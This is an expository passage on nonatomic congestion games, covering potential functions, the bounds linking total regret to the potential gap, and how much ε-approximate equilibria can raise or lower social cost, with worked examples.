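Suppose we replace each driver in the two-driver game with one unit of continuous traffic, and both streams detour. Each detour has latency 1 + 1 = 2. Each stream's direct road, which the other stream is using, has latency 1, and a single tiny driver who joins it does not make it slower. So drivers leave their detours, and the potential falls from 2 to its minimum of 1 when everyone takes their direct road. The bad equilibrium of the original game existed only because each driver was large enough to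 slow the road she joined.

Convexity also implies that all equilibria have the same social cost. If two flows both minimise Φ, then Φ is constant on the straight line between them. This requires every road's latency to be constant between its two loads, so each route takes the same time in both flows.

Dupont and colleagues prove that an exact potential generally does not exist once travellers contribute unequally to congestion, even when each traveller is negligible. Electric cars, for example, may need different amounts of energy from a charging station. If congestion depends on a single total weight, we can still multiply each traveller's cost by her weight and use the integral as a potential. This usually fails if latencies depend on several totals, such as the number of cars and the energy they need. Dupont and colleagues prove that equilibria still exist under fairly general conditions,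 using a fixed-point argument in which they add random noise to the travellers' costs and then let the noise shrink to zero.

### Nearly minimal potential and the average regret

A traveller's regret is her latency minus that of the fastest route available to her. Let G be the total regret of all travellers in a flow x, and let δ be the amount by which Φ(x) exceeds the minimum of Φ. G and δ bound each other.

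**Low regret implies low potential.** Let y be a flow of minimum potential. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

δ = Φ(x) − Φ(y) ≤ sum of f_e(x_e) · (x_e − y_e) over all roads.

The right-hand side is the total travel time in x minus the time the travellers would spend on their routes in y if latencies stayed as they are in x. No choice of routes can save more than G at these latencies, so δ ≤ G.

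**Low potential implies low regret.** Let z be the flow in which everyone takes a route that is currently fastest, and move a fraction θ of the way from x to z. At the start of this shift, Φ falls at rate G. As the fast routes fill up, the fall slows. Suppose that L bounds the curvature, meaning the second derivative of Φ with respect to θ along the line. Then Φ falls by at least

θG − θ²L/2.

It cannot fall by more than δ. If G is at most L, we can choose θ = G/L, which gives G²/(2L) ≤ δ, and therefore

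G ≤ √(2Lδ).

This covers every case with δ ≤ L/2, because moving all the way (θ = 1) shows that G ≤ δ + L/2 ≤ L. For one unit of traffic on routes of at most h roads, where each road's latency rises by at most s per unit of load, we can take L = 2hs.

The square root is necessary. Suppose one unit of traffic splits between two roads with latency x, with 51% on one and 49% on the other. The potential is only 0.0001 above its minimum. Travellers on the busier road could each reduce their latency by 0.02 by switching, so the total regret is 0.0102. The curvature here is 0.5202, so the bound √(2 · 0.5202 · 0.0001) is also 0.0102.

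Neither bound limits any single traveller's regret. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 takes a road with constant latency 100, and the rest take a road with constant latency 1. The potential is 0.0099 above its minimum, and the average regret is also 0.0099, but each traveller on the slow road could cut their latency from 100 to 1 by switching. With one unit of traffic and total regret G, we can conclude only that at most a share G/t of the travellers have regret of t or more. If G is 0.01, up to a tenth of them could have a regret of 0.1.

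With finitely many players, if the potential is within ε of its minimum, no player can save more than ε by switching. In a continuous flow, a single traveller's switch does not change the potential, so a nearly minimal potential limits only the savings available to a noticeable share of the traffic.

### How far approximate equilibria can shift the total cost

In Cheng and Jiang's convention, a continuous flow is an ε-approximate equilibrium if every route in use takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest route. The total regret is then at most ε/(1 + ε) of the social cost, so the potential is also close to its minimum. With linear latencies, the social cost is at most 2Φ, so a flow with ε = 0.01 has a potential within about 2% of the minimum.

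The social cost can change much more than that. In the ten-stage trip from earlier, the social cost is 9% below that of the exact equilibrium, but the potential is only 1% above its minimum (5.05 versus 5). The potential is flat near its minimum, so shifting a small share p of the traffic changes it by an amount of order p². The social cost is generally not flat there, so it changes in proportion to p.

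Cheng and Jiang (November 2026) determine how much the cost of an ε-approximate equilibrium can differ from that of the exact equilibrium. For latencies of degree d and small ε, it can be lower or higher by a fraction of at most about √(dε). Their exact bounds are attained for every ε and do not depend on the number of roads or populations. The older approach compares each flow with the optimum, and for linear latencies it cannot rule out a saving of up to 25% or an increase of more than 33%, however small ε is.

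Their argument for the saving splits it into two parts. Let C be the social cost of the exact equilibrium.

1. Keep everyone on her equilibrium route, but give each road the latency it has in the approximate equilibrium. Let T be the amount by which the total cost falls.
2. Now move everyone to her new route at those same latencies. Let R be the amount by which the total cost rises. The overall saving is T − R.
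3. Because the first flow is an exact equilibrium, a large T requires a large R. For linear latencies, R is at least T²/C.
4. Because the second flow is an ε-approximate equilibrium, R is at most ε(C − T).

Steps 3 and 4 together imply that T is at most about √ε · C. In the ten-stage trip, C is 10, T is 1 and R is 0.1. The approximate equilibrium has ε = 1/90, so both limits on R equal 0.1. No game with linear latencies can therefore have a larger relative saving at that ε.

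The shape of the network can make the change much smaller. We build a series-parallel network from single roads by repeatedly joining networks end to end or side by side. If all drivers share a start and a destination in such a network, and no route has more than h roads, the largest saving is about hε for small ε, and the largest increase is ε. With routes of up to three roads and drivers who tolerate a 1% delay, a navigation app could cut the total travel time by about 3% at most. In networks that are not series-parallel, the change can be of order √ε even when no route has more than three roads.
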